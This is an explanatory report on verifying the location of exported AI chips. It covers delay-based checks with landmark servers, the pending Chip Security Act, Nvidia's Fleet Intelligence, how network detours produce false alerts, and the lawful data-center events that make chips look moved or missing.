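# False alerts, silent chips and alert triage in location-based export enforcement for AI chips

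## How an exported AI chip is checked and what raises an alert

The United States restricts exports of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A controlled AI chip is such a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centers, or a server that contains one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the restrictions. An export license from BIS specifies the chips' destination, user and declared use. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow.

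Keeping track of a chip after export is hard, partly because it may change hands several times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a chain that can run from the chip designer Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many small, scattered resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a later resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and its inspectors face deception. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which dummy servers with labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped to China.

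Remote checks could avoid the need to rely on stickers, because the chip proves its identity over a network while a server estimates how far away it is. Lawmakers and Nvidia are both moving toward such checks. A failed check produces an alert, which records that the chip's location did not match its registered site, could not be confirmed, or was never received. Somebody then has to find out whether the cause was smuggling, a network fault or a routine move of the hardware.

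### A delay-based check, step by step

The remote method that Avellar and Grunewald set out is delay-based location verification. The chipmaker first gives every chip a unique secret key, stored securely on the device, and sets up landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places in or near the main data-center hubs. A central register lists the site where each chip belongs. BIS can then ask the exporter or the user, at intervals, to start a check, which runs like this:

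1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has not used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. The name for this signed proof of identity is attestation.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, which gives the round-trip time, and confirms that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
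4. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be and compares it with the registered site.

Without the signature, a dishonest owner could have any machine in the right building answer. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply in advance and play it back.

Light in optical fiber travels roughly 200 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip. Suppose a chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km away, checks it. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be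 up to 4,000 km away, so it could be in either city.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, although it doesn't show which building the chip is in. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because congestion or a roundabout route can cause the same delay, and telling these causes apart is a separate problem. The operator therefore has to tolerate some extra delay, which smugglers can exploit. If a Kuala Lumpur chip still passes at 35 milliseconds, a chip in Shenzhen on a direct private cable might pass too. Avellar and Grunewald list this use of spare "dark" fiber to shorten the delay, along with deliberate detours that lengthen it and the capture of a landmark server. Their remedies are the register and a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

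They still rate the method as highly effective, and cite estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. There is less practical evidence for the method than that rating suggests. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

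### Three kinds of alert

A mismatch is an answer that places the chip away from its registered site. If the Kuala Lumpur chip answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of Hong Kong. Network trouble cannot explain such a fast answer, because it only adds delay. But the register may be out of date, or the owner may have had permission to move the chip.

An unconfirmed location is a weaker finding. The chip responds with a valid signature, but the response is too slow to tie the chip to its registered site, or the landmarks give inconsistent results. An invalid signature also leaves the location unconfirmed, and it may mean that someone has tampered with the chip.

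The remaining kind is no answer. A silent chip is one that has stopped answering location checks or has never started. Every exported chip is silent at first because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method works only once a data center has installed the chip and connected it to a network. A landmark server cannot distinguish a chip in a warehouse from one stolen off the truck. What silence proves, if anything, needs separate discussion.

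A false alert is an alert from a chip that nobody has diverted. The term refers to the chip's legal status, so an alert can be false even when the measurement is accurate, as when a company lawfully moves its servers and forgets to update the register. The false-alert rate is the share of lawfully held chips that raise an alert in a stated period. Sensitivity is the share of diverted chips that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that come from diverted chips. If one alert in twenty comes from a diverted chip, precision is 5 percent, however many other diverted chips raised no alert.

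The sensitivity of location checks also depends on the kind of diversion. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data center operator may need a license to start using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator that does this without a required license has diverted the chips without moving them, so they will pass every location check.

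### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December 2026, so it did not require any delay-based check. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 28 June, its House sponsor proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad.

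Huizenga would allow other mechanisms besides location checks by ping (the timed exchange with a landmark server). One is periodic on-site audits or inventories. Another is periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary finds reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for. (The bill calls these statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographic attestations.) The Secretary could also accept any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone astray, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, presents the audit option as protection for data centers that keep their chips offline. These chips could not respond to a ping, so a law that required pings would make all of them silent chips.

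Under Huizenga's amendment, the mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or one that the Secretary adds. If a reseller diverted chips from Malaysia to Thailand against the terms of the license, the mechanism would not have to catch it unless the Secretary had added Thailand. The amendment also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or any physical change to hardware. A failed check would leave the chip running, and investigators would have to handle everything after the alert.

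The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the annual defense bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, after the Senate had failed, 50 to 46, to open debate on its own, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The chip measures could be included when leaders of the two chambers negotiated a common text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The article cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said that the bills had changed little. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of the same day that Scott had signaled his support.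 Leaders had yet to release the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Passage looks likely, since Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for half a century. Even then, if the one-year deadline in the June version survives and the President signs in December 2026, the final rule would not be due until December 2027.

Industry has fought the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could do it, though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for AI Safety calls the trade groups' position a Catch-22 because they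 want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone deploys it at that scale.

The complaint is fair, but the trade groups have a point about false alerts. A prototype can show that an H100 can sign a challenge and that a server can time the response, but not how often lawful chips would fail the check across hundreds of data centers with different networks. A trial on a large fleet whose owners cooperate would help establish that rate, and Nvidia already has such a fleet.

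### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Its chief executive was due to answer questions from three House committees the next day about chips reaching China. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out computing power for AI. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

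Nvidia markets Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to monitor the health of thousands of GPUs, but the software can also give their approximate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Infobae notes that Nvidia had earlier confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, without saying whether it would be used against smuggling. Country-level location data is enough to identify a chip in China, but not one that has moved to a different user in the same city. Nvidia also says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or a penalty for cloud companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

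The figure of 100,000 counts the chips that the software covers and doesn't show how many have passed or failed a location check. It also dates from a period when the tool was optional. Companies that chose to let Nvidia's software monitor their chips are unlikely to include many smugglers, so this fleet would be a poor guide to how common diversion is. It would be fairly good for measuring false alerts, because nearly every alert in it would probably be false.

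### Who would receive the alerts

In Avellar and Grunewald's delay-based scheme, the chipmaker runs the landmark servers that record the results, so it would see a failed check first. BIS would depend on the results of checks it had requested. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an anomaly should lead to a video inspection or a site visit by BIS or accredited private auditors, but no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

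The reports BIS would receive under the Chip Security Act depend on which wording survives. When the bill passed committee in March, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described a duty on chipmakers to share "credible information" about potential diversion, Asianet Newsable reports. A chipmaker would then review the raw alerts and pass on only those it believed. Huizenga's June version says the final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. Such a rule would send BIS far more reports, many of them about chips that are where they should be. The amendment leaves the Secretary to decide, after public comment, who must report. Banks have faced the same question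 of where to set the reporting threshold for decades with suspicious transactions.

Fleet Intelligence reports to the customer first. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia's release, which describes a tool with which customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." On that description, the cloud company holds the record and BIS sees it when it audits, perhaps months after a chip has gone. Nvidia does not appear to have announced any duty on the customer to report an alert before then, so the arrangement is weak if the customer is the smuggler.

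No operator of a chip-location system appears to have published a false-alert rate. Nvidia is the obvious candidate to publish one, but press reports of its November announcement give the number of chips covered and not the number of alerts.

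## Telling network delay from real movement

How often lawful chips fail a location check depends largely on how the operator converts delay into distance. The safest method uses only the speed of light in fiber. It almost never rules out a chip's true position, but it often leaves several countries possible. Methods that also use data from ordinary internet traffic give narrower answers, some of which are wrong.

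### The distance bound

The limit of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time follows from the 200 km of fiber that light covers in a millisecond. Suppose that a chip is d km from a landmark server in a straight line, and that the cable route between them is L km long. The round-trip time (RTT) in milliseconds is then

RTT = 2L/200 + Q + P

where Q is the time that messages spend queuing in congested equipment, and P is the time that the chip and the machines around it take to process and sign the challenge. Neither can be less than zero, and no cable route is shorter than the straight line, so L is at least d. Dropping Q and P and putting d in place of L can only make the right-hand side smaller. That gives RTT ≥ 2d/200, or

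d ≤ 100 × RTT.

On a map, the limit is a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be somewhere inside it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies this bound to a landmark in Osaka. A message from a chip in central Tokyo takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't plausibly be in China. A circle of that radius does reach North Korea, but IAPS thinks such a fast reply from there is extremely unlikely because the country has so little connection to the global internet. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms one way, which increases the radius to 4,848 km, and IAPS concludes that the chip could be in China. But a chip in Tokyo could show the same delay if its messages took a bad route.

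Congestion and detours only add delay, so they can make a circle too big but never too small. The chip's true position is therefore always inside the area where the circles overlap. Proving that a chip is in a forbidden country requires that whole area to lie inside the country, so added delay alone cannot produce that result for a chip that is lawfully elsewhere.

Network delay can make the circle too large to be useful. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, 356 ms gives a radius of 35,600 km. No two points on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a circle that size doesn't rule out any location.

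An operator worried about radio or laser links that are faster than fiber can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which makes every radius 50% longer. IAPS warns that many chips close to a landmark, perhaps more than half, would then fail to answer quickly enough. It bases this on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real ping times, so the figure is a rough guess, but it suggests that the strictest version of the check would routinely flag lawful chips.

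### What calibration gains and what it risks

A chip is usually much nearer than the bound allows. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) found in *BFT-PoLoc* that servers with a 30 ms round trip were roughly 400 to 1,500 km away, while the fiber bound allows 3,000 km. They designed their system for blockchain networks, where participants may earn money by claiming a false location.

Each landmark first pings servers at known places. The system plots distance against delay and draws a non-decreasing curve through the farthest servers seen. On such a curve, a 30 ms delay means a distance of at most about 1,500 km. To check a machine, each landmark within 2,000 km of the machine's claimed site sends it 20 packets and keeps the lowest round-trip time. The system then uses the curve to convert that time into a maximum distance r.

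The next step is to ask how far from its claimed site the machine could be. If the landmark is a km from that site, the answer in a direction at angle α to the line running from the landmark through the site is

R = √(r² − a² sin² α) − a cos α.

Directly away from the landmark, R is r − a. In the opposite direction, back through the landmark and out the other side, it is r + a. With r = 700 km and a = 300 km, the machine could be up to 400 km from its site in the first direction and up to 1,000 km in the second, so a check needs landmarks on several sides. For each direction, the system discards a set share of the lowest R values, in case some landmark operators are dishonest, and takes the smallest that remains. Sheng and colleagues call the largest result over all directions the uncertainty.

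They tested this on 450 devices in the United States belonging to RIPE Atlas, a volunteer measurement network, and on 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico for which they claimed false US locations. A limit of 1,000 km caught all 206 false claims, but it also rejected 5 percent of the honest US devices with 450 landmarks, 15 percent with 37 and 20 percent with 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 km lowered the 5 percent rejection rate to 2 percent but let through a tenth of the false claims. With the plain fiber bound and 450 landmarks, about 33 percent of the honest devices would have failed the 1,000 km test.

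Those percentages are the closest thing here to a measured false-alert rate, but they don't transfer directly to chips. Many RIPE Atlas devices are on home connections, which should be worse than a data center's, and a trial in the United States is weak evidence about cables in Southeast Asia. The percentages still cast some doubt on the IAPS estimate that several dozen landmarks would probably be enough for the whole world. IAPS has an easier task, since it only needs to show that a chip is outside the restricted countries and most of the world is far from them, but a few dozen landmarks may be too few near China.

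Unlike the fiber bound, the calibrated curve can exclude a chip's real site. The curve is based on how fast traffic has been in the past, and a chip on an unusually direct route can be farther away than the curve allows.

An unsigned proposal that shares the IAPS report's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, takes more of this risk. It draws on interviews with several geolocation researchers and adapts the BFT-PoLoc method, but its curve lies above about 95 percent of the calibration points instead of all of them. This makes the circles tighter, but about one in twenty fails to contain the true position. If 20 landmarks check a lawful chip and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one circle wrongly excludes its site is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Real errors are probably not independent, but an operator using such a curve can't treat one landmark's exclusion as proof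 that the chip has moved.

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) estimates a server's most likely position without using trusted landmarks. Each server in the network measures its delay to a random set of 40 to 80 others, and every pair exchanges 200 probes in each direction. The system takes the shortest delay in each direction, averages the two and converts the result to a distance using typical internet speeds. It then searches for the position that best fits all the distances. To name a country, it draws a circle around each of the other servers to mark the farthest away the target could be, given the speed limit of fiber, and lays a grid over the area where the circles overlap. It scores each grid point by how well it fits the delays and picks the country with the highest total score.

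In simulations with 1,000 servers in 15 European countries, the median error was 103 km and VerLoc placed servers in the right country 92 percent of the time. On 943 real servers in Europe, the median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because a minority of the estimates were far off. The servers' true positions were taken to be the towns their operators had reported, so some of the error may come from those reports. Mistakes were more common in small countries and where the other servers all lay in one direction. The other servers lay in one direction in 95 percent of the mistakes in Spain, which is at the corner of Europe, and in about 20 percent of those in Romania.

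A method that picks the most likely position always returns one, even if it fits the measurements badly. An 8 percent chance of naming the wrong country is tolerable when choosing which chips to look at next, but far too high for an accusation of smuggling. Kohls and Diaz partly deal with this by adding a confidence score, the share of a server's measurements that fall within plausible speeds. About two-thirds of the real servers passed their threshold, with a median error of 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest.

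### Where the extra delay comes from

Congestion is the easiest cause of delay to filter out because it comes and goes. Queuing never makes a reply faster, so the lowest of many round-trip times is the one with the least queuing. If one ping in ten meets no queue, 20 pings have an 88 percent chance of including at least one such ping, and 200 are almost certain to. Pings sent within the same second all meet the same congestion, though, so it helps to spread them over a day or more.

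An indirect route is harder to correct for, because every ping takes it. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. The extra 3,550 km would add about 35 ms to every round trip, so taking the minimum of repeated pings would not remove the delay.

Network detours have ordinary causes. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that internet providers in places with less developed networks may send even domestic traffic through another country. A cloud company's private backbone can also add delay, for instance by carrying traffic to a distant exchange point before handing it over. The proposal therefore recommends putting landmarks in data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers. When a ship's anchor cuts an undersea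 cable, traffic moves to a longer route and may stay there for weeks until the cable is repaired. An alert rule that resets after a day or two would treat all the chips behind that cable as suspicious.

Proxies and VPNs, which pass traffic through an intermediate machine, also lengthen the path. Sheng and colleagues tried VPNs on eight devices in Europe and South America that claimed to be in the United States. The lowest uncertainty was about 5,000 km without a VPN, and uncertainty rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst cases with one. The longer path makes it harder for a smuggler to fake a location, but it also makes it harder for a lawful company in Malaysia to prove its location if its security policy sends all outgoing traffic through its head office in Frankfurt.

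Each millisecond of processing time adds 100 km to the radius. Most AI chips can't run the exchange with the landmark, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the signed messages. Kohls and Diaz point out that operators can allow for computing time that is roughly constant, but variable computing time adds noise. Allowing too much time can cause a false alert. If the operator subtracts 5 ms for signing and a chip needs only 2 ms, the circle's radius is 300 km too small, and the circle may exclude the chip's real site.

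A landmark with the wrong coordinates does similar damage, and it invalidates even the fiber bound. This could happen quite easily if the operator rents landmarks from cloud providers, which can move a virtual server between data centers. Calibration curves also become less accurate as networks change, so operators need to redo them regularly.

Sites near a border allow very little extra delay. If a landmark is a km from the chip's registered site and b km from the nearest forbidden territory, a reply takes at least a/100 ms and must arrive in under b/100 ms to rule that territory out. All other delay, from bends in the cable to signing the reply, has to fit into (b − a)/100 ms. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so even a landmark inside the Gdansk data center would leave only 1 ms. More landmarks won't help much there. The unsigned proposal suggests using authenticated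 signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, as an extra check for border sites. The chip owner would have to install an antenna to receive them.

### A Malaysian data center on two routes

The landmark for the Kuala Lumpur chip is 300 km away in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply in under 20 ms rules out China. The delays below are assumed. They include 4 ms for equipment and signing, and exclude delay from congestion.

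| Landmark and route | Round-trip time | Greatest distance from landmark | Rules out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, direct | 7 ms | 700 km | Yes |
| Singapore, by way of Hong Kong | 55 ms | 5,500 km | No |
| Hong Kong, direct | 29 ms | 2,900 km | No |
| Kuala Lumpur, local | 4 ms | 400 km | Yes |

On the direct route, the chip passes easily. But if the data center's internet provider exchanges traffic with the landmark's network only in Hong Kong, each message travels about 2,500 km north and 2,600 km back south, and the chip becomes unconfirmed without having moved. A chip smuggled to Hong Kong would answer the Singapore landmark in about 30 ms, much sooner than the lawful chip would over this detour.

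A best-fit method could mistake the routing detour for smuggling, which is worse than leaving the chip unconfirmed. If its calibration treats each millisecond of round-trip time as 70 km, the detour puts the chip 3,850 km from Singapore, and the reply to Hong Kong puts it 2,030 km from Hong Kong. Only two points fit both distances. One is in the Philippine Sea, where there are no data centers, so the method would place the chip at the other, in Qinghai province in western China.

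Adding a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, on a network that connects locally with the data center's provider, clears the chip immediately. Its measurement places the chip inside a 400 km circle around the landmark, regardless of the delays the other landmarks measure.

### When to measure again, add a landmark or open a case

The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would compare measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings. Before any formal investigation, it would also trace the network path and ask the internet provider about it. That path check matters more than the proposal suggests, because a lasting detour produces a perfectly consistent pattern. Waiting is also the wrong response to a surprisingly fast reply, since congestion can't cause one. A better rule treats slow and fast replies differently:

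1. *Clear the chip* if any landmark gets a reply fast enough to rule out every forbidden country, as long as no circle based on the fiber bound leaves out the registered site. Slow replies to other landmarks don't count against it.
2. *Measure again* if every reply is slow. Each landmark sends at least 20 pings at several times of day over three days, and the operator keeps the lowest time. (The three days are a judgment; a site with heavy traffic may need longer.)
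3. *Add a landmark* if the lowest times stay high and steady. It should be in the same city or on the same provider's network. The operator also traces the route and times an ordinary machine known to be at the registered site, which shares the chip's route if the chip is really there.
4. *Open a case* if that machine answers quickly and the chip still doesn't. Open one immediately if a fast reply puts the registered site outside the fiber bound, after checking the landmark's coordinates and the allowance for signing.

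If the ordinary machine responds as slowly as the chip, the network is probably causing the delay, and more pings won't help. The chip's location stays unconfirmed until the operator gets some other proof of it.

IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean someone has moved the chip, but that new connections at the data center could have the same effect. The comparison with a neighboring machine also helps here, since a new route should change both machines' delays together.

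### GPUs on Chinese internet addresses

A much cheaper way to locate a chip is to look up its internet address in a database that maps addresses to countries. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava relied on such addresses when it reported 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in China, where US rules tightly restrict their sale. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the 32 were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs that Lava found on addresses assigned to China.

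Lava found the GPUs because data-center operators had left a monitoring program, Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, open to the internet. The program reports each GPU's exact model and unique identifier without requiring a password. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes four scans between March and May that found more than 12,000 GPUs, 1,967 of them in China. The Vanguard USA also gives a total of more than 12,000 but puts more than twice as many in China. Neither account explains the difference.

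Lava warned that a proxy, VPN or tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware was somewhere else, and said the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred." Press coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* discusses how the chips reached the company's "server racks", although it also reports that Lava could not say where they physically were. Nvidia did not deny the findings but dismissed smuggling as a "nonfactor".

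The chips may well be in China, since it would be odd to run a Chinese proxy in front of eight-GPU servers in a place like Johor. But an IP address lookup doesn't limit how far the chips could be from the listed location, and it can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Kohls and Diaz cite earlier work on Tor, an anonymity network, in which 194 of 6,042 relay servers, about 3 percent, were in a different country from the one in the address database. Smugglers can exploit the same weakness by giving a chip in Shenzhen a Malaysian IP address.

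The monitoring data are also unsigned, so anyone could publish a fake list of GPUs. A signed reply to a landmark in Shanghai within 2 ms would prove the chip's identity and show that it was within 200 km of the city. Until someone gets such a reply, the unique identifiers are probably the most useful part of Lava's finding. If Nvidia can match them to its sales records, investigators can ask the original buyers where the chips are now.

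## Lawful data-center events that make chips look moved or missing

If investigators ask an original buyer where a chip is, the answer will often be ordinary and lawful. The chip may be in a warehouse, at a repair depot abroad, or switched off while electricians work on the data hall. Each case looks different to the monitor, the organization that runs the location checks.

### Moves from delivery to disposal

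A new chip is silent until somebody installs it, and its first reply may not come from its registered site. Server builders test finished machines before shipping them. If the test network is connected to the internet, a chip bound for Kuala Lumpur could first reply from a factory in Taiwan and then go silent through weeks of shipping, customs and storage. The monitor would record a location mismatch followed by a disappearance, as it would if the chip had been stolen from the factory.

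Shipping and warehouse records can help account for chips that haven't been installed yet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the license with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that travels with the goods, and the warehouse's receiving reports and inventory logs. They propose this only for a random sample, since following every chip through every reseller isn't feasible. For most chips in storage, the monitor will therefore have little more than an expected installation date.

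Large orders also come online in stages. Suppose a data center receives 2,000 chips in January but has enough power to start only 500 a month. If the register lists all of them as due online by the end of January, it will produce 1,500 false alerts. Listing a separate date for each batch would avoid these alerts.

Moving an installed chip 10 km across town changes the shortest possible round-trip time by at most 0.1 ms, too little to distinguish from ordinary network variation, so the monitor detects only the chip's silence in transit. A move abroad produces a location mismatch, and the alert is false only if the export authorization allowed the move. A company can announce a move in good faith and still lack the license for it, so the register should record the license reference along with the new address.

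Repairs are more complicated because they can change which chip identity responds from a site. Suppose a GPU fails in Kuala Lumpur and the owner sends it to the maker's depot in Taiwan. The old chip goes silent, then may respond from Taiwan when a technician powers it up. Meanwhile, its replacement, which has a different secret key, starts responding from Kuala Lumpur, where the register has no entry for it. This one repair can cause three alerts, and a fourth may follow months later if the maker fixes the old chip and sends it to a different customer as a replacement.

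BIS could cause the same confusion with its own inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the agency pick chips at random and ask their owners to ship them to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip can't respond to a landmark while it is being shipped. If BIS lends the data center a reserve chip in the meantime, as they also suggest, an unfamiliar identity will appear in the original chip's slot.

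Data centers also keep some working chips out of use. The Korean cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, and three servers, or 24 chips, were spares. A spare on a shelf could not answer a location check, but a machine on "warm" standby could. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, keeps warm standby machines that test themselves before they join a job, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* by Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025).

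Machines suspected of faults also end up idle. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping machines with a history of faults out of large training runs, even after repair, because they are more likely to fail again. ByteDance sometimes pulls a whole group of machines from a job because finding the faulty one would take too long. Some of the machines it pulls are presumably healthy but may go offline for tests anyway.

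Resale and scrapping still seem rare for the relevant chips. The blogger Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that AWS had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. AWS has an interest in showing that its chips last, but the claim is plausible because people still rent A100s. A resold chip should reappear under its new owner. A scrapped chip should never respond again, so the monitor should mark its identity as retired but keep it on the list, because any later response would show that the chip had not been destroyed.

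### Ordinary causes of silence

A chip can also go silent without leaving its rack. Analysts can first check how many nearby chips went silent at the same time. If one chip is silent while the other seven in its server respond, it has either failed or been removed. If all eight are silent, the server has probably shut down or lost its network connection. A silent rack suggests a faulty switch or power supply, and a silent site suggests a power cut, a planned shutdown or a firewall.

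Planned work routinely interrupts chips in data centers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists what interrupted a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Host maintenance caused 6.2 percent of the interruptions, system reboots 5.6 percent, and network switches or cables 5.3 percent. Any of these could stop a healthy chip from answering a location check.

Problems with the building also cause trouble. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs concerned hardware, 46 percent software, and 13 percent the facility or its environment. It also reports that some optional health readings could disappear for days. ByteDance was collecting those readings from its own machines, so an outside monitor should expect gaps too.

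Faults in shared network equipment are rarer, but each one can affect many chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba for the switches that connect the servers in a rack to the rest of the network. Each month, 0.051 percent of these switches crash or have a critical error, and 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches fail. At that rate, a fleet with 1,000 switches would have a crash or critical error about every two months. Alibaba connects each server to two switches, so a single crash doesn't cut the server off.

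A network fault that stops a training job may not affect location checks. Lablup's cluster has physically separate networks for computing, storage and management. If chips there responded to landmarks through the management network, they could still pass the checks while the computing network was down.

A new firewall rule that blocks the landmark's address stops the location check but leaves the chips working normally, so no customer complains. Unlike a power cut, which the owner will hurry to end because it loses them money, the block costs the owner nothing and can last until the monitor asks about it.

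Operators may also keep chips offline deliberately for long periods. A company may switch off racks for months because it has no work for them or can't get enough electricity. Military contractors, banks and hospitals may run chips on networks with no outside connection. For those sites, the register should record that silence is normal and which audit or inventory replaces the ping.

### Failed updates and expired certificates

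A firmware update can stop a whole fleet of chips from reporting overnight. Firmware is the software built into a chip or its server, and a bad version may stop the chip from starting or break only the location check. Some attestation services also compare a chip's firmware with a list of approved versions. If the monitor does not add the new version to the list, healthy chips will fail the check.

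A certificate is a signed file that confirms a key belongs to a particular machine, and it expires on a set date. If the certificates for the chips' keys expire, replies will still arrive on time, but the monitor can't accept their signatures, so the chips' locations become unconfirmed. If the landmark server's certificate expires, the software on the chip's side may not connect, and the chip then goes silent.

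Chip-location systems are too new to have a public record of either failure, but both have happened elsewhere on a large scale. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. In December 2018 an expired certificate in network software from Ericsson cut off mobile data for customers of O2 in Britain and of operators in several other countries.

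CrowdStrike withdrew its update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, which took days. O2's customers had their data service back by the next day. The monitor should therefore expect chips to return gradually after a bad firmware update, as staff get to them, but nearly all at the next check after it renews a certificate on its own server. Any chip still silent after that check needs a separate explanation.

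Faults in the landmark are the easiest to diagnose if the monitor keeps a few chips of its own at known sites and checks them along with everyone else's. If those chips fail the check too, the fault is probably in the service.

### Failed jobs, repaired chips and removed chips

Published failure rates for GPUs range from under 1 percent a year to several percent a month, mostly because they measure different things. For a register, the most important figure is the number of chips that physically leave the data center.

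The clearest count of chip replacements comes from Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Staff replaced four of the A100s because they would not start, and two of the H100s because of memory errors that the chips' repair mechanism could not fix.

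Six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years come to 0.45 percent a year. Avellar and Grunewald use this rate to estimate that a fleet of 2,000 chips already swaps about nine a year. With only six replacements, the standard 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.16 to 0.97 percent, or between 3 and 19 chips a year in a fleet of that size. The rate for H100s alone is 0.8 percent, more than twice the A100 rate, but it is based on two replacements. Delta serves university researchers, and its GPUs were busy about half the time or less, so chips in a commercial training cluster may wear out faster.

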